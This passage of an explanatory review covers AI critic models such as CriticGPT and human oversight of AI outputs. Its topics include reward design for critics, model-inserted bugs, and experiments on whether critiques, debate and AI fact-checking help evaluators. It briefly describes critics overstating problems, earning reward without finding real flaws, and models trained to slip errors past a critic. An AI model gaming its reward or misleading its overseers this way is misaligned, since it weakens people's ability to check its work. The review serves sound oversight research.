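CriticGPT then criticized the line that opens the file for reading, on the grounds that someone might need to write to the file, and warned of "unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". The task didn't require write access, and read-only access is the safer default. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that CriticGPT had overstated the severity of the other issues in this code.

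A labeler would probably still rank this critique above one that missed the security hole. Each such choice is reasonable, but if labelers make it often, the reward model may learn to penalize exaggeration only lightly.

### How much scale would the training replace?

A larger model finds more bugs even without special training. To compare the effects of scale and special training, McAleese and colleagues trained models of different sizes, the smallest with about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. At each size, they measured how often ChatGPT and CriticGPT (without search) missed an inserted bug. They then extrapolated ChatGPT's trend and estimated that it would need around 30 times more pretraining compute to match CriticGPT.

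They called the extrapolation naive. None of the models had used more pretraining compute than GPT-4, so the estimate assumes that the trend continues well beyond the data. It also covers only inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had trained on. On detected bugs, ChatGPT could write more comprehensive critiques than CriticGPT could without search, so by that measure it might have needed no extra compute. The estimate also leaves out the months of labeling that CriticGPT required.

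### Rewarding critiques that lead to a correct fix

Since 2025, researchers have often replaced labelers' ratings with an automatic check, in which a second model revises the code using the critique and a program tests the revised code. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 18,820 competitive programming problems that came with tests.

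In the first stage, a 32-billion-parameter model that could see the test results wrote critiques, and the critic learned to write similar ones without seeing the results. In the second stage, the critic wrote several critiques of a single program, which could be correct or faulty. A fixed programmer model then revised the program once for each critique. Critiques whose revisions passed the tests received a higher reward than the group's average, and the rest received a lower one.

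| Feedback to the programmer model | Problems solved | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Test results alone | 9.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Critique, before training | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Critique, after the first stage | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Critique, after both stages | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

All percentages are shares of the problems in one difficult test set. After imitation training, the critic's feedback led to more repairs, but it also broke more correct programs. Reinforcement learning then cut the number of correct programs broken this way by more than two thirds. The trained critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.6% to 23.0% on this set. On another set, however, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained model than with the trained critic's.

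This reward doesn't require the critique to be true or clear to a person. A critic could earn it by sketching a different solution without finding the flaw in the original. Xie and colleagues found that revisions made with the trained critic differed more from the original code than revisions made with self-critique, and took this as a sign that the critic would recommend major changes when necessary. Advice to rewrite a program is useful to the programmer model, but a labeler judging the existing program needs to know what is wrong with it.

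Rewarding only the fix can also distort the critic's verdicts. In experiments on mathematics problems, *Critique-RL* found that rewarding correct final answers made the critic too conservative, so it preserved right answers but repaired few wrong ones. Weighting the reward toward repairs had the opposite effect, and the critic turned more right answers wrong. *Critique-RL* therefore rewarded correct verdicts first, then added the reward for the fix while keeping the verdict reward. *RefCritic* (2025) also combined rewards for the verdict and the fix. *ReCrit* (2026), on scientific problems, gave the largest reward for turning a wrong answer right and the largest penalty for turning a right answer wrong.

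A single revision is a noisy test of a critique, since a model may ignore a good critique or succeed despite a bad one. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) reduced the noise by sampling several revisions per critique and counting the correct ones, which takes more computing. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains the critic alongside the programmer model, so that the critic keeps up with the programmer's current mistakes.

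Much code has no adequate tests. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) used past code reviews instead of tests. One version of its reward was higher when a model that followed the comment made nearly the same edit as the human programmer. A complaint that code is "unnecessarily complex" may be true, but it should score badly because it gives the model little to act on. But a comment about a real bug that the human reviewers missed would also score badly. *Sphinx* (2026) rewarded reviews for covering items on a checklist drawn from the code changes, because a model that gives a review one general grade is easier to fool.

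Some critics still learn by imitation. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small models to imitate the feedback Claude Opus 4.6 gives coding agents in the middle of a task. Imitation needs no human ratings, but it requires a stronger critic to copy.

### Bugs inserted by models

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert subtle bugs, which might resemble a model's natural errors more closely than bugs inserted by people do. Researchers have since tried several ways of producing bugs without labelers.

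The simplest method uses a program to introduce bugs through small mechanical changes. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes 7,358 buggy functions, each made by changing one thing in a correct function, such as a comparison or a number. A checker model could either call a function correct or give an input on which it fails. Running the original and altered functions on that input shows whether the checker is right, so a hallucinated bug earned nothing. Calling a function correct earned 0.3 points, whether or not it was correct. If a valid failing input earned 1 point, the checker would score best by offering one only when it had more than a 30% chance of being right. Half of the training functions were correct, so that the checker wouldn't learn to call everything buggy.

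When a model writes the errors, they have to be verified, as *SPC* (2025) did for mathematical reasoning. One model altered a step in a correct solution, and another completed the solution from both the original and the altered step. The altered step counted as an error only if the original led to a right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never did. *SPC* then trained a critic to catch such steps and trained the first model to get them past the critic. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) also trained models against each other, and found that other models had more trouble correcting the resulting errors than errors from training without an opponent. The 2024 labelers had gained a similar benefit by checking their bugs against a critic.

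Several projects have used model-made bugs to train models that repair code, and critics trained on such bugs could face the same difficulties. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports that a model simply told to insert bugs made superficial one-line changes. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had agents add features to existing software and collected the bugs they introduced by accident. Training on 1,200 of these bugs worked slightly better than training on 3,000 from other collections.

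Harder bugs aren't necessarily more realistic. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) found that when one model wrote bugs and another learned to fix them, the bugs could become difficult but unrealistic. The repair model got better at fixing model-written bugs but worse at fixing human-written ones. A critic for model-written code can be weaker on human mistakes, but it still has to find the bugs that models write without being asked to.

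### OpenAI's later reviewer

In 2025, OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex, its model for programming. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. The new reviewer can search the whole code base and run code. In tests, these abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved the results further.

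The developers aimed for comments with a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes the equivalent of another 10 through distraction and lost trust. A comment with a 50% chance of identifying a bug that would waste two hours has an expected saving of 60 − 5 − 5 = 50 minutes. If a comment about a misleading variable name is 90% likely to be right and would save 4 minutes, its expected saving is 3.6 − 5 − 1 = −2.4 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out.

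Trębacz and colleagues trained their code reviewer separately from the automatic checks used to train models that write code. They warned that using one system for both jobs could make it fail at both. More false alarms are acceptable in the training checks, which can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real software wouldn't have.

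## Did the code critics help paid reviewers find more bugs?

In 2024 tests by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, labelers who started from CriticGPT's comments caught more bugs and wrote more comprehensive critiques of code than labelers who worked alone. The assisted labelers caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself. For bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, other labelers preferred the assisted critique about 60% of the time. But the assisted critiques also contained more false alarms than unassisted ones, and nobody reported whether they took less time to write.

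### Starting from a blank page or from a draft

The labelers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They declined only 4% of the tasks, usually because a task was broken or not in English.

Some labelers wrote a critique from scratch, while others started with a form containing CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete each one and add their own. A comment stayed unless the labeler deleted it, so a labeler in a hurry would pass doubtful comments along. In the 2022 project, a model's critique entered the labeler's list only if she clicked to adopt it.

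Labelers then rated four critiques of the same code side by side. They never rated their own critiques and didn't know whether a person, a model or both had written each one. McAleese and colleagues compared scores only within each set of four, because labelers are more consistent within a set than across sets. If one labeler gives two critiques a 5 and a 4 and a stricter labeler gives them a 3 and a 2, both still prefer the first critique.

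The raters had a description of the known bug. They also judged whether a critique was comprehensive, meaning that it missed no clear and severe problem. If the code had a second bug that nobody had described, a rater might overlook it just as the critique's writer had.

### Inserted bugs and detected bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested critiques on two kinds of known bug, and neither gives an even contest between people and models.

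Inserted bugs were harder for people to find than detected bugs, but less natural. CriticGPT had an advantage on inserted bugs because it had trained mostly on code containing them, although labelers had checked the bugs against earlier critics to avoid easy ones.

Detected bugs are better evidence about the errors labelers encounter in their normal work. But an earlier labeler had caught each one, so the set leaves out the bugs people overlook, where a critic could help most.

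These are the preference rates for detected bugs. The last column is a rough conversion to the more familiar 95% interval.

| Critiques compared | First one preferred | 69% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT vs. unassisted labeler | 62.8% | 60.5 to 65.1 | 58 to 67 |
| Assisted vs. unassisted labeler | 60.4% | 58.0 to 62.8 | 56 to 65 |
| CriticGPT vs. ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6 to 65.8 | 57 to 69 |

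A 69% interval extends about one standard error in each direction, so it makes the results look more precise than the usual, wider interval would. Even the wider intervals exclude 50%, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the three results. The first two rates are too close to show whether raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques with or without a person's changes.

CriticGPT's lead was much larger on inserted bugs, where raters preferred its critiques to those of unassisted labelers over 80% of the time, compared with 62.8% on detected bugs. Those rates equal odds of more than 4 to 1 on inserted bugs and about 1.7 to 1 on detected ones. McAleese and colleagues plotted such rates as Elo scores, which translate into probabilities in the same way as a reward model's scores, but on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, CriticGPT led by more than 240 points on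 inserted bugs and about 91 on detected ones. ChatGPT, without special training as a critic, also beat the unassisted labelers on inserted bugs. A chart in the appendix shows that the models caught roughly 70% to 80% of inserted bugs, far more than the labelers did.

These figures for inserted bugs are for models working alone. McAleese and colleagues report that labelers with help wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques for both kinds of bug, but the paper gives a preference rate only for detected bugs.

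The researchers also read some of the critiques that labelers wrote without a model's help, to see why they had done worse than the models. They thought the main reason was that labelers made fewer comments, followed by gaps in knowledge, such as of a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of the bugs. They thought some people could surely outperform the models, but that these labelers were representative of the experienced ones who produced OpenAI's training data.

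If short critiques were the main problem, CriticGPT may have helped partly by giving labelers more comments to start from. Simply telling labelers to keep looking after the first bug might have achieved some of the same improvement, but the researchers didn't test this.

More recent evidence shows that models can find bugs that people overlook. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced 1,000 bugs in public software to the code changes that introduced them. Human reviewers had caught some of these bugs before the change was merged into the main code, while others had passed review and were discovered later. AI agents then reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug.

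The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only its top five comments. Overall, it found 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Agents did much worse on private code from one large company, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. Yang and colleagues tested agents without human partners and measured only whether the agents found the known bug, so an agent's other comments could be false without lowering its score.

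### A 60% preference is not a 60% improvement

If CriticGPT had made no difference, raters would have preferred the assisted critique 50% of the time, so the 60.4% preference rate is about ten points above no effect. It doesn't mean that labelers found 60% more bugs or worked 60% better.

A preference rate also hides how often help made a difference, because a tie counts as half a win for each side. Consider two invented sets of 100 pairs:

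| | Assisted critique better | Tie | Unassisted critique better | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 20 | 80 | 0 | 60% |
| Second set | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% |

In the first set, help improved one critique in five and made none worse. In the second, the assisted critique was better in most pairs but worse in 40, which would worry a developer much more. The rate also doesn't measure the size of each difference. An assisted critique can win a comparison by finding a serious security hole or by phrasing the same comment more clearly.

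OpenAI's announcement is easy to misread because it opens with the claim that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time" and explains only further down that the figure is based on a second labeler's preference between two critiques.

Several news reports turned the 60 percent rate into a 60 percent improvement. Heise online's *CriticGPT* says that people who use both CriticGPT and ChatGPT for coding "perform 60 percent better" than people who use only ChatGPT. It also misdescribes the participants, who were paid to review code, not writing it with ChatGPT. The article later mentions a 60 percent improvement in avoiding errors, which the researchers never measured. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI finds GPT-4 human reviewers aided by CriticGPT outperform non-AI counterparts* claims that CriticGPT improves labelers' performance by 60%. The Decoder's *CriticGPT* came closer,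 reporting better assessments in 60 percent of cases.

The number of additional bugs found can't be calculated from a preference rate. A 60% improvement in bugs found would mean, for example, that a labeler who found five of ten bugs alone found eight with help.

### What people added to the critic

The labelers' main contribution was to remove bad comments. Two measures help to describe this:

- precision = real problems reported / all problems reported
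- recall = real problems reported / all real problems in the code

Suppose a program has four serious bugs, and a critic makes six comments, three of which each identify a different bug. The critic's precision is 50% and its recall is 75%. If a labeler deletes two of the three false comments, precision rises to 75% and recall stays the same. If she also deletes a correct comment by mistake, precision falls to 67% and recall to 50%.

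McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick. Models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones. A developer can therefore make a critic look more capable just by having it report more problems.

Their results for the four kinds of writer ran in this order:

| Writer | Comprehensiveness | Nitpicks and hallucinated bugs |
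|---|---|---|
| Unassisted labeler | Lowest | Fewest |
| Labeler with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | More than an unassisted labeler, fewer than CriticGPT |
| CriticGPT | Higher than ChatGPT | Fewer than ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT | Higher than an unassisted labeler | Most |

The search procedure described earlier lets a developer trade precision for recall by making CriticGPT's critiques shorter or longer. Labelers working with CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone at any of those settings, because they made fewer false or trivial complaints at the same level of comprehensiveness. This is the best evidence that the labelers were still useful, since from the preference rates alone it would seem that OpenAI could have used CriticGPT's critiques unchanged.

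Labelers who received a critique to work from often left its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded comments or added new ones. This explains why assisted critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Deleting comments can improve precision, but labelers can raise recall only by finding something the critic missed.

Labelers need knowledge even to delete the right comments. In one of the paper's examples, CriticGPT reviews a short program that a person wrote to encrypt and decrypt messages. One comment is that the program imports its encryption library under the wrong package name, which could cause a clash with an older, insecure library. Another is that the program discards the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated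 bug, but they don't say which. The comment about the tag is correct, so the hallucination is probably the one about the package name. To dismiss it confidently, a labeler would need to know how that library is installed, and gaps in such knowledge were one reason labelers missed bugs.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that CriticGPT's rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs was still quite high. Newer systems still face a trade-off between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, but it is less severe. OpenAI found that instructions could make its later Codex reviewers report as many findings as possible instead of only the most certain and critical problems. GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole code base, had both higher precision and higher recall than GPT-5.

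### Fifty minutes, with nothing to compare

Unassisted labelers took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique, a pace of nine or ten per eight-hour day, even though the code was short. In the training data, answers with inserted bugs averaged about 400 tokens, which is less than a page.

McAleese and colleagues don't report how long labelers took with CriticGPT's help, so the experiment doesn't show whether it saved time. The comments could have sped labelers up by pointing to faulty lines, or slowed them down by giving them false reports to disprove.

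The missing figure affects how good the 60% looks. If assisted critiques took 30 minutes, OpenAI could collect five in the time three unassisted ones take, and they would also be better on average. If they took 75 minutes, it could collect only two in that time, and the extra time spent on each might explain some of the improvement.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, measured time directly in an independent experiment and found that giving developers a review to start from saved no time. They recruited 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, and the developers completed 72 reviews under three conditions. In the first, they reviewed the code unaided. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, which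 they could freely change. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had prepared this review but told the developers that an AI tool had generated it.

Even the perfect review didn't make developers significantly faster. They still had to understand each comment and check it against the code, which took about as long as looking for problems themselves. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), which studied software developers using an automated reviewer, also found no conclusive evidence that it saved time or effort.

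### Help that redirected the search

The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment didn't find more of the planted problems with ChatGPT's help either. The median share found was 50% with or without its review. ChatGPT's reviews already listed 42% of the problems on average, so developers who started from them added very little.

If these developers had searched as carefully as they did alone, and if people and ChatGPT missed problems independently, the two together would have found about 71% of the problems (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). People and models find many of the same problems, so the achievable figure was lower. Still, the actual result of 50% suggests that ChatGPT's comments replaced part of the developers' own search. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines of code across all their reviews, while those who started from ChatGPT's comments commented on 371 and mostly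 stayed close to the places ChatGPT had mentioned.

Reviewers who were given ChatGPT's critiques did report more problems in total, an average of 11.8 per review instead of 7.7, and they kept 89% of ChatGPT's points. Many of the additions were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3 and gave an average of 2.2 to the planted problems, 1.8 to other problems that people had found unaided, and 1.6 to ChatGPT's additional ones. In one program, ChatGPT missed a planted bug that made the conversion to hexadecimal use base 8 instead of 16, but elsewhere it suggested adding explanatory comments to code that was already clear.

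Differences between the experiments could explain why this result seems to contradict OpenAI's. CriticGPT had special training and found far more inserted bugs than unassisted labelers did, while ChatGPT's reviews here contained somewhat fewer of the planted problems than the developers found on their own. Also, most of the planted problems, such as duplicated passages or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain. Only 22% of the problems in the Java programs and 36% of those in the Python programs were defects in what the code did.

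The experiment was also small. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, ChatGPT's help had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted problem. But the standard error is large enough that the data fit anything from halving the odds to doubling them, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

In both experiments, people mostly worked with the comments they received. Developers given the perfect review usually kept all of it and so found every planted problem. On this evidence, a better critic leads directly to better assisted reviews, but people won't reliably make up for what the critic misses. Even the best agent that Yang and colleagues tested missed more than a quarter of the bugs. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments. That would preserve their independent search but probably take longer.

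### Problems in "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to look for mistakes in data OpenAI had already collected. They took a large set of ChatGPT answers that one labeler had rated flawless. Most did not involve code, although CriticGPT had trained on code. CriticGPT wrote one critique of each answer without using its search procedure. When the critique identified a problem, another labeler reviewed the answer alongside the critique.

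In 24% of these cases, the labeler judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second labeler gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of answers that a first labeler had called flawless.

The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged. SiliconANGLE (2024) instead reported that CriticGPT had found errors in 24% of the "flawless" datasets. McAleese and colleagues don't give the share of answers that CriticGPT flagged, so readers can't calculate the rate for the whole set. If it flagged half, for example, labelers would have confirmed problems in 12% of all the "flawless" answers. If it flagged a quarter, they would have confirmed problems in 6%, the same share as in a second reading without critiques, but would have reviewed only a quarter as many answers.

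The comparison between 24% and 6% therefore combines at least two effects. CriticGPT may have picked out answers that were worse than average, and its critiques may have helped labelers see what was wrong with them. Either effect would be useful, and using CriticGPT to choose which answers to review again produced four times as many low ratings per review.

A third possibility is that some critiques led labelers to lower the rating of a good answer. A figure of 24% could mean that, out of 100 flagged answers, 24 had serious problems and labelers recognized them all, or that only 12 did and labelers accepted a false criticism of another 12. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that labelers sometimes make mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems, but doesn't estimate how often.

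McAleese and colleagues found that the reward model could help choose which answers to review. Critiques it scored highly were more likely to have found a problem and less likely to contain a hallucinated one. This suggests that the critiques were informative, but labelers again made their judgments with the critiques in view, and a persuasive critique might score well with both the reward model and the labelers.

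Two checks would separate these effects. One group of labelers could reread the flagged answers without the critiques, which would show how much worse than average those answers were. Experts with plenty of time could then examine the answers labelers had marked down and count how many of the problems were real.

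## Do evaluators with AI help reach more accurate verdicts?

Evaluators with AI help sometimes reach more accurate verdicts, but there is little direct evidence that OpenAI's critic models help them do so. In the clearest test, from 2024, critiques didn't significantly help labelers tell working programs from faulty ones. Other kinds of AI help have raised verdict accuracy in controlled tests, but people often became more accurate only where the AI was already right, while correcting fewer of its mistakes.

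### How more flaws can leave verdicts unchanged

Suppose a labeler has to say which of two programs is correct. If she has a serious complaint about only one of them, she picks the other. If she has complaints about both or neither, she guesses. Let *h* be how often she finds a serious fault in the faulty program, and *f* how often she thinks she has found one in the correct program. Then:

verdict accuracy = ½ + (*h* − *f*) / 2

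Only the difference between the two rates matters. In this invented example, an evaluator judges 100 pairs alone and 100 similar pairs with each of two critics.

| | Faulty programs she complains about | Correct programs she complains about | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40 | 10 | 65 |
| With critic A | 65 | 35 | 65 |
| With critic B | 65 | 15 | 75 |

Critic A helps an evaluator find 25 more real faults, but her verdicts are no more accurate overall because she also reports faults in 25 more correct programs. Critic B helps her find the same real faults, and she dismisses most of its false reports.

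A true complaint about a correct program can still mislead an evaluator if she treats a minor fault, such as a confusing variable name, as serious. In the 2022 project, critiques led labelers to report more flaws in both honest and misleading summaries, and most of the extra flaws were minor. The higher counts therefore don't show that labelers got better at telling good summaries from bad ones.

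### Choosing the program that works

For most of their work on CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more problems leads to better judgments. They also tested verdict accuracy directly, using problems like those in programming competitions, where tests show whether a solution is correct. They sampled ChatGPT many times on hard problems to collect pairs of solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed. A critic then wrote a critique of each solution. Labelers had 20 minutes to choose the solution that passed, and they couldn't run the code.

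The measured effect of the critiques on labelers' accuracy was small and could easily be due to chance. Accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so better help could have improved it.

McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic had too little computing power compared with the programmer. If only one in 200 of ChatGPT's attempts at a problem passes, the researchers can find that one by running the tests, but a critic of similar ability has a single attempt to explain what is wrong with one of the failed attempts. They didn't study whether much more computing power would have helped the critic.

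The test also used an early critic, about the size of GPT-4, without the search procedure that later made CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive. Labelers had 20 minutes and could not run code, whereas in the bug-finding experiments they could run code and took a median of 50 minutes. A labeler who can run a program can check in seconds whether it fails on an input named in a critique, but tracing the program by hand might take most of the 20 minutes. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a better critic could do for a labeler with ordinary tools. But this is the only test of OpenAI's code critics that measured whether labelers reached the right verdict, and choosing between two answers is also what labelers do when they provide comparisons for RLHF.

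### Choosing the better summary

Before Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list flaws, they also tested verdicts by having labelers compare answers, sometimes with the help of critiques. There was no objectively right choice, so they planned to treat the combined judgment of five unassisted labelers as correct and see whether critiques brought a single labeler closer to it.

Critiques written by people helped labelers reach more accurate verdicts, and the improvement was statistically significant. The improvement with model-written critiques was small and not statistically significant. Labelers chose faster with help, but detecting any effect on accuracy took far more labeling than the researchers had expected, so they dropped the task and counted flaws instead.

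Human-written critiques improved verdicts, so a good enough critique can help. The model's critiques were helpful less often than people's, which could explain why they had less effect.

The drawback of using the majority verdict of five labelers as the standard is that people often overlook the same flaw. If each labeler were right 75% of the time and they made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But when most of the five miss a flaw, a labeler who notices it with a critique's help is marked wrong. A critic therefore gets no credit under this method for pointing out flaws that people usually miss.

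### Giving the other side a chance to reply

When a labeler sees only a critique, nobody defends the answer. Suppose a critic reports that a program for averaging delivery times crashes on days without orders, but an earlier part of the program already removes those days. The labeler has to discover this herself. In a debate, a second AI system defends the program and can point her to the relevant line. This could protect her against convincing false alarms, as long as she can check the reply. McAleese and colleagues thought a single critique might be substantially weaker than debate or other multi-step procedures.

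Early experiments gave mixed results. Most used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that judges were more accurate when the debating models were more persuasive. Bowman and colleagues (2022) tested people working with a model instead of judging a debate. The human-model teams answered more accurately than either the people or the model alone, on the stories and on a broad set of exam questions.

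Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, reviewed this research and concluded that debate helps when the AI systems know something the judge doesn't. When the judge has the same information, she gains little, and extra turns don't add to the benefit. In the story experiments, debaters could quote from a story the judge hadn't read. These experiments are only indirect evidence about code review, because the labeler already has the whole program in front of her, though the critic may still know more than she does about, for example, a Python library.

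Debate also needs a reliable way to recognize good criticism. When Saunders and colleagues had their model choose between honest and misleading summaries, it chose less accurately using its scores for its own critiques than using its direct estimate of whether each summary had flaws. They concluded that a simple two-step debate based on such scores would probably work less well on their task than training on ordinary human judgments, though it might still work with larger models.

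### Critiques of critiques

Evaluators can also judge critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging that judgment is easier still. At the first level, a participant reads two people's answers to a question, explains what is right or wrong with them, and gives their own answer. At the next level, another participant reads the same two answers and two such critiques, then also gives an answer.

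The 32 participants, all with bachelor's degrees, worked on 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. They had up to 20 minutes per question at each level. The last column shows the accuracy of a vote among first-level critiques that took about as much total work as one second-level judgment.

| Subject | Answering alone | Critiquing two answers | Judging two critiques | Voting among critiques |
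|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level. The time per question usually fell, for example from 18.4 minutes to 15.8 in English, though it rose slightly in mathematics. But these times cover only the last person, who can draw on the work of four others. The vote is the fairer comparison. One question is worth 1.6 points, and judging critiques beat voting by more than that only in mathematics and the figure puzzles. In the other three subjects, having more people work on a question seems to explain nearly all of the gain.

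Wen and colleagues then had the participants judge a model's work on harder questions. On the mathematics questions, participants scored 43.8% working alone, and Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available language model, scored 63.3%.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 43.8% | 23.2 |
| Two of the model's answers | 68.8% | 25.4 |
| Two answers and two critiques | 70.3% | 21.3 |
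| One further level of critiques | 65.6% | 22.9 |

People who saw the model's work were more accurate than either people or the model alone, and they took about as long as they did without it. Most of the gain came from seeing the answers. Adding critiques raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but adding the next level lowered it by more than that. In tests with a smaller model, accuracy in both mathematics and English rose through the second level, then fell slightly at the third. These results support using one round of critiques more than adding further rounds.

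### What evaluators see affects how much they rely on it

AI help can make evaluators less accurate if they over-rely on it, meaning that they accept it when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured over-reliance by asking labelers to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already established the right verdicts for 1,918 sentences. A separate AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran this AI fact-checker many times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

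The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a single labeler and 80.6% for a majority vote of several. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore looked for ways the AI could help people judge these sentences more accurately. They tested nine displays of the AI's work against a condition with no help, using different labelers for each. The table shows how accurate individual labelers were with some of the displays.

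| Display | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures. Labelers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed them too readily. Their accuracy rose 15 points when the AI was right and fell about 16 when it was wrong. Labelers who saw only the search results and quotations had to draw their own conclusions, and they did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

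This was the only display that raised overall accuracy significantly, with a *p*-value of 0.023. If none of the nine displays had a real effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one *p*-value this low. When the researchers repeated the experiment with this display, labelers' accuracy was again high, at 75.1%, but many had practiced on earlier rounds and there was no new unassisted group for comparison.

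The quotations no longer helped significantly on the difficult sentences after labelers had more practice, by which time unassisted labelers' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. At that point, a display that included verdicts and confidence made labelers perform significantly worse. OpenAI's code reviewers were already experienced, so they may not benefit from the kind of help that suits beginners.

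Labelers averaged about four minutes per sentence across the ten groups and about the same in the repeat with quotations, so the quotations don't seem to have saved much time.

Jain and colleagues also tried a one-turn debate, in which labelers saw one full case that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. These labelers scored 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below labelers without help. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but they also didn't benefit when it was right. They may have ignored the debate, which was twice as long as any other display. The model also had no training in arguing for both sides.

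The researchers offered some labelers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right, but labelers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unassisted labelers when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues and later researchers both cite earlier work in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to give their own judgment first. This takes time, because evaluators have to do some of the work before they get help.

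A critique resembles the displays of reasoning and verdicts more than the quotations, because it states what is wrong and why. A code critic could instead give the labeler an input on which the program should fail and let her run it. If the critic was wrong, the program would work and she would see that. This wouldn't work as well for a missing theme in a summary, which no single test or quotation can confirm.

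### Higher accuracy, fewer corrections

Two studies from 2026 used a wider range of tasks to test whether people who get help from an AI correct its mistakes or mostly adopt its right answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) used questions from nine existing collections, including science exams, fact-checking, long stories and deception detection. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people working alone scored 28.4%. When they saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, they scored 38.3%, just above GPT-5-mini's own 37.7%.

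People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when GPT-5-mini was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. They seem to have improved mainly by adopting its correct suggestions.

Xu and colleagues also tested a form of decomposition. GPT-5-mini split each question into parts and answered them, people answered the parts where it had low confidence, and the model combined the results. Accuracy rose by 10 points on fact-checking, 25 on questions about long stories and 18 on a set of very hard exam questions, though each figure comes from about 30 questions or fewer. Accuracy didn't rise on the three deception tests. The researchers thought the model had split these tasks by the topic of the conversation, although the question was whether the speaker was being deceptive.

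Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting AI agents' unsafe plans, detecting lies and checking facts. Three people judged each item, and the most common answer counted as the group's verdict.

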